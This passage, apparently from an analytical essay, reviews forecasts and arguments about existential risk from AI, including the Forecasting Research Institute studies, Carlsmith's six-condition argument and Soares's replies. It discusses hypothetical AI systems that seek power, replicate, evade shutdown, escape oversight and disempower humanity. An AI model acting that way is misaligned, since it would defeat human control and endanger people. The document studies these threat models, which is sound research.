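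| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

By the end, the least worried member of the concerned group almost agreed with the most worried sceptic. The two groups' medians had moved slightly closer, but the sceptics' arguments don't seem to have been the main reason. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three credited how politicians and the public were reacting to AI after GPT-4's release. Another had shifted some probability to takeovers that leave people alive, which the definition excluded. Sceptics moved in both directions, and one doubled an estimate after noticing that most other people's were higher.

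### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement, starting with lack of engagement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and they summarised each other's views before looking for cruxes. Most sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with outside experts on AI risk.

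In a survey at the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched fairly well. For example, both groups wrote that sceptics doubt AI could kill literally everyone, and that concerned people think nobody knows how to solve the alignment problem.

The concerned group's own list of arguments began with the claim that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the list left out this important argument. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in their summary but "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer, since they acknowledge that understanding an argument deeply may require more than being able to summarise it.

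### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the population falling below half its 2023 level, and the typical person rating their life below 4 out of 10.

| Period in which one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
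| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The last row comes from a separate question about the chance of avoiding all of these outcomes, and the median answers were 60% and 70%. Because that question was separate, the sceptics' figures for the three periods don't add up to 30%.

The concerned group and the sceptics gave similar probabilities (medians of 40% and 30%) to the general claim that AI will do severe and widespread harm at some point, but very different ones (20% and 0.12%) to one case of it, an existential catastrophe this century. These results are compatible because people can give the same probability to a general claim and divide it differently among the cases it covers. Existential catastrophe accounts for about half of the concerned group's total and about one part in 250 of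 the sceptics'. Ratios of medians are rough, but a difference this large would remain even with a good deal of error.

The broader question included less extreme outcomes and extended the deadline from 2100 to a thousand years. Including those outcomes while keeping the 2100 deadline reduces the ratio between the groups' estimates from about 170 to less than five. Extending the deadline removes most of the remaining difference.

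Much of the probability that the sceptics gave to bad outcomes from AI this century was for futures in which most people survive but live badly. Their median forecasts were 4% for very low well-being caused mainly by people misusing AI, for example to create a global surveillance state, 2.5% for unintended very low well-being, and 1% for the population falling by more than half. So a sceptic and a concerned participant may share a general worry about AI but have different outcomes and dates in mind, such as a dictatorship in 2300 for the sceptic and extinction in 2050 for the concerned participant.

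Even so, several sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One said that a 1% risk was high, and another that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

### Different routes to extinction

The same survey divided extinction by 2100 according to who intended it, if anyone did.

| Cause of extinction | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
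|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI deliberately causes it | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes it, but neither people nor AI intend it | 3% | 0.01% |

Deliberate action by AI makes up about three quarters of the concerned group's total risk estimate, while the largest part of the sceptics' estimate is misuse by people, at about half. The surveys of 2020 and 2021 did not show whether the most worried researchers also favoured particular scenarios. In this sample the most worried people did, but the figures are medians from 11 people on each side, and the sceptics' figures are so small that a slight change in anyone's answer could change their order.

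These medians also don't show disagreement within each group. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that members of the same group disagreed about which AI dangers were most likely and how likely they were. Its researchers suggested that future work could identify these schools of thought and test whether they affect people's forecasts. Until someone does this, a group's overall estimate can't be treated as an estimate for one shared scenario, even among people chosen because they were worried.

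The groups did agree about one long-term development. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks, with medians of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Three sceptics said it would never happen. In explaining the gap, sceptics argued that:

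- some important tasks would still need people
- robots would improve more slowly than software
- society might decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive

They also saw no strong reason to think AI systems would develop goals that call for killing everyone. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that differing long-term expectations explain much of the disagreement.

### How to measure a crux

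If people disagree about AI risk mainly because they expect different things by 2030, learning the answers to a few well-chosen questions should reduce their disagreement. To compare questions, Rosenberg and colleagues used value of information, a measure of how much a person expects to learn about AI risk from each answer.

Let U be an AI catastrophe by 2100 and C a possible crux. In the version the researchers used:

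value of information = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

D measures how far a new probability p is from an old probability q:

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happens, and p is right, the divergence is how much their score improves on average when they switch from q to p. The logarithm makes a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% count for more than it would on a linear scale.

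In the researchers' example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. With base-10 logarithms, D is 0.0080 for the rise and 0.0027 for the fall. The value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045.

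The researchers divide that number by the value of a perfect question, one whose answer would show for certain whether the catastrophe happens. For someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, a perfect question is worth 0.217. Alice's question is therefore worth about 2% of a perfect one, which would have made it one of the better questions for the concerned group.

A dramatic event can score poorly if a person considers it very unlikely. The median sceptic would raise their estimate to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, but gave that only a 0.25% chance. A low estimate also limits how much a person can expect to raise it. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later moving to 1% or above, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% estimate already contributes 0.1% to the current one. During the project, one sceptic told others there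 was perhaps a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change the sceptic's own forecast, almost certainly upwards, then realised that the forecast must already be too low and raised it.

### The questions that would move each group

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Participants then made forecasts on 33 of them, taking about ten minutes for each, and spent about an hour on each of four questions. The table gives the groups' median answers for some of the events, all with a deadline of 2030.

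| Event | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Risk if it happens, concerned | Risk if it happens, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of AI risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
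| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0.75% |

For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's top question was about five named researchers, who include Christiano, Ngo, Shah and Soares, but the median sceptic found that question uninformative. Participants may have assumed that if people whose judgment they trust became more or less worried, something important must have happened. They were probably not planning to copy their peers.

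The concerned group's other top questions were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and actual demonstrations of AI seeking power. Six questions had no value for the median member of either group, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release.

These answers suggest which scenarios people have in mind. A theoretical solution to alignment would cut the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2%, so nearly all the risk that person sees seems to come from misaligned AI. The median sceptic's estimate would stay at 0.10%. The sceptic may worry mainly about misuse, or may distrust the experts who would decide whether alignment had been solved, since the concerned group would choose them.

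Most participants treated each event as a clue to what else would be true in 2030, so their answers don't measure how the event itself would affect the danger from AI. For instance, someone might become more worried on learning that Congress had passed strict AI laws, because something alarming had probably prompted the laws.

### The best shared crux

The question that brought the groups closest was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two participants, given the aliases Yael and Blake, who were the median pair in a ranking of all 121 pairings of a sceptic and a concerned person.

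| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptic) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 31.5% | 15% | |
| Current estimate of catastrophe | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 points |
| Estimate if evaluators find them | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if they don't | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 points |

A positive finding would make both Yael and Blake more worried, but Yael much more so, which would widen the gap between them. They are expected to converge only because Yael would become less worried if evaluators found nothing.

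The researchers combined the two forecasts into a 22% chance of a positive finding and used it to estimate that the expected gap would shrink by 5.35%, or about 1.2 of the 22.7 points. The percentage is correct on their logarithmic scale, but weighting the two gaps directly gives a reduction of about one point.

Even this small reduction depends on combining the forecasts. By Yael's own probabilities, her average estimate after learning the answer is 22.9%, the same as before, as it must be for anyone with consistent forecasts. The average falls only because the calculation replaces her 31.5% with a lower probability that reflects Blake's doubts. The crux is therefore useful mainly because Yael and Blake make different predictions about 2030, and one of them will turn out to be closer.

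Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that no single question they studied explains much of the disagreement. They did not ask how people would respond to several surprises at once, so a combination of events might explain more of it. The percentages for separate questions can't be added together because the events are related.

### Disagreement inside the groups

The concerned participants disagreed about whether the evaluators' finding would be bad news. Some said it would mean dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Others would be reassured that evaluators could catch these abilities in time, or expected governments to respond.

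Rapid economic growth divided people in the same way. The concerned group gave a median chance of 43% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. Of the 22 participants, ten said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people can control very powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign of how powerful AI had become. The concerned group itself was split six to five, so people can apparently share an overall estimate of the risk but disagree about how a catastrophe would happen.

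Some of the answers were also unstable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about two growing AI disasters, the median answer was that the risk would rise to 37%. After about an hour on the same question, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

The concerned group's forecasts about policy also poorly predicted how its members would later change their estimates. Members often said that new AI policies would barely affect their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates substantially that spring because policymakers had begun to pay attention. Conditional forecasts are hard to make, and there is little evidence on whether anyone makes them well. The sceptics' smallest figures deserve extra caution because the answer format strongly affected estimates of tiny risks in the institute's earlier experiment.

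Finally, the researchers considered whether the groups disagreed because they differ in more than their views about AI. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and were more willing to trust long theoretical arguments. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humanity would survive alongside something more intelligent.

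### Conditional trees

The questions in the 2023 project came from a debate between opposing groups. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find better questions by interviewing people individually. A conditional tree is a diagram of events that would make an outcome more or less likely, in this case AI reducing the human population below 5,000 by 2100.

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, then to name events that would substantially change that estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening, usually for three dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea led to one of the most valuable questions. They turned the ideas into 75 precise questions.

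The questions were precise. One was about a "warning shot" in which people lose power to automated administration. Its answer is yes if, by 2030, any of several things happens in a country, such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year or stopping at least 5% of voting-age adults from taking part in a national election.

Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their view of human extinction caused by AI. The researchers compared 13 of the questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

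| Question | Average value to superforecasters, as a share of a perfect question |
|---|---|
| AI causes large numbers of deaths and the response is ineffective | 6.34% |
| Automated administration takes power from people | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI system that seeks power | 1.59% |
| Pathogens capable of causing extinction become feasible | 1.37% |
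| Best question from the forecasting websites | 0.28% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every website question. Among questions with a deadline of 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the website questions, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among questions with later deadlines, they were on average eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is a little unfair to the websites, which mostly choose questions because people find them interesting in themselves. The superforecasters also spent no more than a minute on each forecast.

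Both experts and superforecasters found questions about concrete harm informative. Experts also cared about how capable AI becomes and whether developers align it, while superforecasters were less interested in alignment. Experts found it relatively informative to ask whether an aligned AGI would exist by 2070, for instance. McCaslin and colleagues call the evidence for this difference weak, but the difference matches the 2023 project, where sceptics looked for evidence of AI causing harm and concerned participants looked for progress on alignment.

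The match is weaker evidence than two independent results would be. Open Philanthropy funded both studies, and both found experts partly through recommendations from the funder and the researchers' own contacts. Of the 21 experts interviewed, 13 put the probability of extinction from AI above 10% and only one put it below 1%. The superforecasters were more sceptical, so it is impossible to tell whether people prefer different questions because of their training, their forecasting skill or how worried they already are. A study that included worried superforecasters and sceptical AI safety researchers could begin to separate these explanations.

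### Results so far

The tournament's participants expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. Superforecasters predicted that AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, a September 2025 follow-up found that both groups had badly underestimated short-term progress, and that superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that occurred.

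The experts' Mathematical Olympiad forecasts were closer to the outcome than the superforecasters', which counts slightly in the experts' favour. It does not show that their 3% estimate for extinction is better than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Faster progress weakens the sceptical argument that dangerous AI will not arrive by 2100, but both groups in the 2023 project already expected very capable AI by then. They also disagreed about what goals such systems would have and how society would respond, which a mathematics competition does not test.

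Events have effectively settled at least one of the 2030 cruxes. Participants in the 2023 project estimated the chance that AI would be responsible for solving one of several famous mathematical problems, including the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The median estimate was 10% among the concerned group and 20% among the sceptics. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, that he had developed with Anthropic's model Claude. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers will formally decide whether the proof resolves the question, but it appears to fit the question's wording.

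Neither group expected this to change its estimates much. If AI solved such a problem, the median estimate of catastrophe would be 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics, compared with 23.75% and 0.10% if it didn't. Both groups considered the event unlikely, but it happened three years before the deadline. Their forecasts imply that it should leave nearly all of their disagreement in place.

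The question about evaluators should be more revealing, but its criteria are strict. AI must show that it can acquire resources, plan its own replication, and resist people who try to switch it off, all in real conditions or in tests that closely simulate them. The 2026 Singapore document describes agents that pay their own running costs, which is relevant to the first ability, but a positive answer also requires evidence of the other two.

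## Whether doubts about scenarios weaken the general case

Doubt about a scenario should lower someone's overall estimate of AI risk only to the extent that the estimate depends on it. Many researchers say their concern comes from a general argument that would hold however events unfolded. If so, sceptics have to find a fault in the argument itself, and its supporters need evidence for it beyond the scenarios that illustrate it.

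### Six conditions for catastrophe

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith breaks a general argument into six conditions for a catastrophe by 2070 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold. The argument concerns AI systems that make plans in pursuit of objectives, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy.

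Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked outside reviewers for their own estimates, and a group of superforecasters gave theirs in 2023. The table compares Carlsmith's figures with those of the superforecasters and three reviewers: Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*; the philosopher David Wallace; and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team.

| Condition | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Wallace | Engineer | Superforecasters |
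|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build such systems | 65% | 77% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 75% | 30% | 80% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 95% | 10% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 95% | 75% | 90% | 5% |
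| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | Not given | 70% | 40% |
| Stated overall probability | 5% | 65% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Carlsmith multiplies the six figures:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%

He made the report public in April 2021, and in a note added in May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the conditions. He asks readers not to rely much on the numbers. His low and high estimates for the conditions gave totals of about 1% and 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. The 5% leaves out misuse and war, and it is a minimum for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, because such AI could cause one without meeting all six conditions.

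None of the conditions specifies how a takeover would happen. Carlsmith does not assume rapid progress, self-improvement or a single dominant system. He notes that chimpanzees have lost power to humans even though no single human or institution rules the world. A reader can therefore reject the "Superintelligence" scenario and still accept most of the argument.

Doubts about a scenario's details can still weaken the general case somewhat. Carlsmith thinks slower progress would give people more time to notice and correct failures, which makes the fifth condition less likely. If someone who accepted his figures lowered that condition's probability from 40% to 25% because they no longer believed in rapid progress, the total would fall from about 5% to 3%.

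### Where the reviewers disagreed

Wallace and the engineer both put the overall probability at 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would be able to build such systems by 2070. The engineer thought developers almost certainly would, but expected early failures to alert people before a system did enormous damage.

The difference matters once the systems exist. If the first condition came true and nothing else changed, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17%, and the engineer's to only about 2.5%. AI has advanced so quickly since the reviews that Wallace's 10% for that condition looks too low, though he might now revise his other answers too.

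The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three conditions and far more optimistic about the rest. The product of the first three probabilities is about 42% for them and 21% for Carlsmith, while the product of the last three is 0.5% for them and 25% for Carlsmith. The superforecasters' doubts were therefore mostly about what dangerous systems would achieve, not about whether developers would build them. If AGI arrives by 2070, they put the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%, so some of their disagreement with Carlsmith is probably about timing.

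Some stated totals do not match the product of the individual figures. The superforecasters' six figures multiply to 0.2%, but their stated total is 1%, because a group's combined answers need not be consistent with each other. Kokotajlo's multiply to 44%, but he put the overall probability at 65%. Presumably he thought a catastrophe could happen without all six conditions being met, or he distrusted the multiplication, since he worried that arguments with many steps mislead people.

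Across all the public reviews, estimates ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares). The reviewers were all assessing the same argument, but their lowest and highest estimates differed by a factor of almost four million.

### What has to go right

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares uses a shorter version of the argument with three conditions. Carlsmith gives them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares gives them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. An argument that requires several conditions can therefore support a high estimate if each condition is likely enough.

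Soares thought even 77% was a bit low, partly because of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to call any single step nearly certain, so adding steps lowers the total. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% will give at most 53% to an event described in six steps, and at most 28% to the same event described in twelve. People may also fail to imagine how much they would have learned by the time the earlier steps had come true. Carlsmith acknowledges these problems, but replies that an argument with very few steps can hide necessary conditions.

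Soares has also argued that survival, not ruin, is the outcome that needs many things to go right. This is a conjunctive model of survival, which makes it a disjunctive model of ruin, because any one failure could be enough. He lists about 16 requirements. For example:

- at least one leading AI organisation must have enough time to align its system
- its researchers must see every lethal problem far enough in advance
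- its managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure
- its staff must not leak the technology to less careful groups

On this basis Soares puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI in our lifetimes above 90%.

If survival depended on meeting 16 requirements, each with an 80% chance, the chance of meeting them all would be under 3% if they were independent and 80% if they were perfectly correlated, so that the world met either all of them or none. Soares accepts that the requirements are correlated, because a society competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. He therefore puts the chance of survival above the product of the individual chances, and at least as high as the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He considers that chance small, citing the American government's response to COVID-19 as evidence.

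Eli Lifland, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, made the related point that a list of conditions for catastrophe encourages readers to imagine one AI system or a few, while lasting safety requires that nobody anywhere deploys a system that takes over. Carlsmith agreed that this was important, but thought that estimating the chance of reaching a good future would bring in too many other questions, such as misuse and risks unrelated to AI.

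A writer can make either catastrophe or survival look unlikely by choosing which one to break into conditions. For the same future, one list might give six conditions that must all hold for a catastrophe, so humanity survives if any one fails. Another might give 16 that must all hold for survival, so a single failure is enough for catastrophe.

One reply to Soares argued that AI doom is not only disjunctive, because a catastrophe from any one AGI project would require four things: the system has goals that give it a reason to take over (35%), its developers fail to align it (25%), it gets access to the outside world (75%), and it is powerful enough to succeed (80%). The author's estimates for the first project, shown in parentheses, multiply to about 5%. The author expected many projects, any one of which could cause a catastrophe, and so put the overall risk at about 25%.

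That 25% estimate depends heavily on how the projects are related. If each had an independent 5.25% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk would pass 25% by the sixth project and reach 93% by the fiftieth. The author expected many projects but kept the estimate at 25% because their outcomes would be closely correlated and developers would get better at alignment. Someone who expected careless companies to catch up with careful ones could get a much higher figure from the same model.

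The author also objected that some of Soares's requirements are almost certain to be met. For example, one requirement is that there be alignment researchers whose work is part of AGI development, which has essentially already happened. A long list with several such items makes survival look harder than it is.

### Stories of survival

Cappelen and Goldstein, writing with the philosopher John Hawthorne, ask how humanity would survive AI instead of how AI would destroy it, and they describe four ways. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If extremely powerful AI arrives, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would. Any one of these is enough for humanity to survive, so AI would destroy humanity only if all four failed.

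The probability of destruction is the chance that the first safeguard fails, multiplied by the chance that each later one fails given that those before it have failed. Someone who gives each of four safeguards a 50% chance of working gets 6.25%. At 90% each, the result is 0.01%, and at 10% each it is about 66%. Moderate disagreements about individual safeguards therefore lead to very large disagreements about the probability of destruction.

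Cappelen and colleagues think this approach moves the burden of proof to the sceptics, who must explain how humanity will survive. For example, someone who gives the two barriers to powerful AI a combined 80% chance of holding must put the chance of survival by the other two routes, if those barriers fail, at more than 75% to keep the overall risk below 5%. They argue that every route faces serious difficulties. A ban would have to last for thousands of years while companies and countries had strong reasons to break it, and an arbitrarily powerful system would require almost perfectly reliable oversight.

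The argument is useful against someone who calls every disaster scenario speculative but has never examined how humanity would survive. But a sceptic doesn't need great confidence in any single survival story. If each of the four has an independent 50% chance of working, the chance of survival is about 94%. The argument also counts every future outside the four stories as destruction, so adding a fifth with the same chance would halve the risk from 6.25% to about 3%. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that other survival stories are possible, but see no reason to think these would justify great optimism.

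Although the paper is about survival, its model has the same structure as Carlsmith's, because in both, catastrophe happens only if several things all go wrong. Calling a model "conjunctive" or "disjunctive" therefore doesn't show whether the risk is high or low. That depends on the probability of each step and how much the steps depend on one another.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

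Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can predict an outcome without predicting the path to it. An amateur playing Stockfish, a leading chess program, can't say which moves will beat them but can be almost certain of losing.

Chess ratings show how certain. If a player's rating is d points below an opponent's, the usual formula gives them this chance of winning, ignoring draws:

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

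In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimates a 1 in 500 chance of beating a master rated 2200, which implies that titotal's own rating is about 1100. Stockfish 14 is rated about 3549, so the Elo formula gives titotal roughly a 1 in 1.3 million chance of beating it. Estimates for such large rating gaps are crude, but anyone can predict that Stockfish will win without knowing which moves it will play.

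This confidence comes from a huge number of past games under fixed rules, between players who both want to win and start with equal forces. There is no such record for conflicts between humans and superhuman AI. The general claim therefore needs evidence that AI will be far more capable than people at tasks outside games, that its goals will conflict with theirs, and that it will start with enough resources to use its abilities.

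People can look for this evidence without choosing a scenario. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks Carlsmith's premises into narrower claims, such as that AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Experiments can test a claim like that even if nobody can describe a takeover.

On capability, MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) begins with the claim that AGI able to do science and engineering would vastly outperform human intelligence immediately or very quickly. Supporters of this view point to Go, where a professional last beat the best program only about a year after a program first beat a professional. But Go is a game with fixed rules and instant results. Carlsmith notes that an AI system trying to improve itself or develop technology might have to wait for physical experiments, laboratories and more computing power.

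titotal tested the importance of resources by playing the engine with a head start in pieces. With an extra queen, titotal won easily by trading off the other pieces. With two extra bishops, the players each won two of four games. With an extra rook, nominally worth only one point less than two bishops, titotal lost about 20 games in a row. Superior skill overcame a moderate disadvantage but not a very large one.

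Humanity would begin with most of the world's factories, weapons and legal authority, which could be like starting a chess game with several extra queens. But companies and governments may hand AI systems many of these resources because the systems are useful, as in Christiano's scenarios. A real conflict also has no fixed set of moves, so a more intelligent opponent might use a technology that people don't know is possible. The chess comparison cannot show how large humanity's advantage would be. To estimate that, people have to consider how AI might gain resources, and scenarios provide that kind of detail.

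Carlsmith makes a similar point in his replies to Soares's comments. He finds stories of AI takeover harder to tell if they don't involve nanotechnology, biotechnology or nearly unlimited hacking. Soares thinks these technologies, along with direct manipulation of human minds and unknown physics, are easily enough to support the argument. Carlsmith adds that methods nobody has thought of may be the largest source of danger.

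If he is right about that, failing to find a convincing path to takeover is only weak evidence of safety. It should still be some evidence, because people have searched for such paths for years and would probably have found more convincing ones if takeover were easy.

In his review of Carlsmith's report, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Ben Garfinkel found it hard to assign a probability to humanity's disempowerment, partly because he couldn't picture what the world would be like, how AI systems would exert power, or how events would lead there. He asked whether a world run by software copies of human minds would count. Carlsmith replied that this depended on whether the copies were human in the relevant sense and whether people had chosen the transition. If people are unsure what would count as losing to AI, they have reason to be less confident in predicting defeat than they would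 be in chess, where checkmate is clearly defined.

Greater intelligence can also favour defenders. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak observes that a much more intelligent player could predict an opponent's strategy and find moves the opponent doesn't know exist. He concludes that if intelligence grows with computing power, and responsible people control most of that power, they should often be able to stop attackers. This defence works only if their AI systems are on their side, so it is a better answer to misuse than to misaligned AI.

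### Speculation without a mechanism

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he criticised the survey for "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism". He also thought vague fears of extinction distracted from more urgent problems. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question.

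Grace's reply is a good defence of the question, since a researcher's overall opinion is worth knowing even if they have no particular scenario in mind. But van Erven's objection limits what we can conclude from the answers. A respondent who gives extinction a 5% chance but can't say how it would happen is reporting a general impression, and thousands of such impressions don't explain how it would happen either. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part for a related reason. He doubted that most respondents would analyse the risks carefully, and wanted funders to pay for research on each risk and benefit instead.

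An argument for AI risk that includes a mechanism needs many steps to explain where a system's goals come from, how it escapes oversight and how it defeats its opponents. But many sceptics distrust long theoretical arguments, as the Forecasting Research Institute found in its adversarial collaboration. No argument could persuade someone who rejects short ones for lacking a mechanism and long ones for having too many steps.

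A more reasonable version of this position is to accept a long argument if its steps have evidence of their own. Engineers trust long calculations about bridges because they have tested the materials and formulas many times. Arguments about AI takeover contain several steps that nobody has been able to test on systems powerful enough for the result to matter.

Carlsmith shares some of this distrust. He writes that his general picture feels like "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He tried to allow for this in his estimates, though he admits this is difficult.

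### New arguments for an old conclusion

Adamczewski, Ngo and Garfinkel all examined how the arguments for AI risk had changed. Many writers had stopped relying on a sudden leap in one system's abilities but were still worried. A sceptic could suspect that they were looking for new reasons to support a conclusion they had already reached. But researchers who repair an argument after criticism also keep their conclusion, so the change alone doesn't show which of the two happened.

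In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, describes a comparable case in climate science. Leading scientists of the early twentieth century disagreed about whether human activity could change the climate because they believed different simplified models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and observation and better models led to today's consensus in the 1980s and 1990s. Those who had thought human activity could change the climate were right, but their early arguments were too weak to settle the question. Nielsen also mentions that many people see AI risk as another misleading prediction of doom, like those about a population explosion or the Y2K bug.

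It would be a bad sign if nobody's estimate of the risk fell when an important argument failed. Garfinkel agreed with much of Carlsmith's report, but his probabilities for its six conditions multiply to only 0.4%. He was least convinced by the claim that systems with almost any goal would seek power, and thought developers might find it easy to select systems that don't. The part that most increased his concern was the discussion of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned. In this case, at least, someone close to the debate treated separate parts of the argument as separate evidence.

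New arguments may also be easy to find whether or not the risk is real. Suppose people worried about AI would find a plausible new argument 90% of the time if the risk were real, and 60% of the time if it were not. Someone who thought the risk had a 10% chance of being real should raise that estimate only to about 14% after learning of such an argument. If the old argument had also become less convincing, the estimate could easily fall overall.

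Selection makes this worse, because people who are already concerned about AI risk tend to notice gaps in the case for safety and to repair gaps in the case for danger. Carlsmith acknowledges that he and the friends and colleagues he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being concerned about it.

The newer arguments make fewer assumptions in one respect, since Carlsmith's conditions don't require a sudden leap. Dropping an unnecessary assumption improves an argument, and the general claim should be more likely than the version that included it. But this is no reason to be more confident in the claim than people were when they mistakenly thought the assumption was almost certain.

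### Doubts about rogue AI

Nielsen argues that public discussion is mostly about rogue superintelligence, and that many people who find that idea implausible then dismiss existential risk altogether.

Nielsen thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, whoever or whatever uses it. Understanding nature more deeply brings both cures and weapons. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to modern electronics and helped lead to nuclear bombs. Nielsen fears that there may be a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could kill nearly everyone, and that superintelligence would help people find it much sooner. Bostrom calls the idea that such technologies exist the Vulnerable World Hypothesis.

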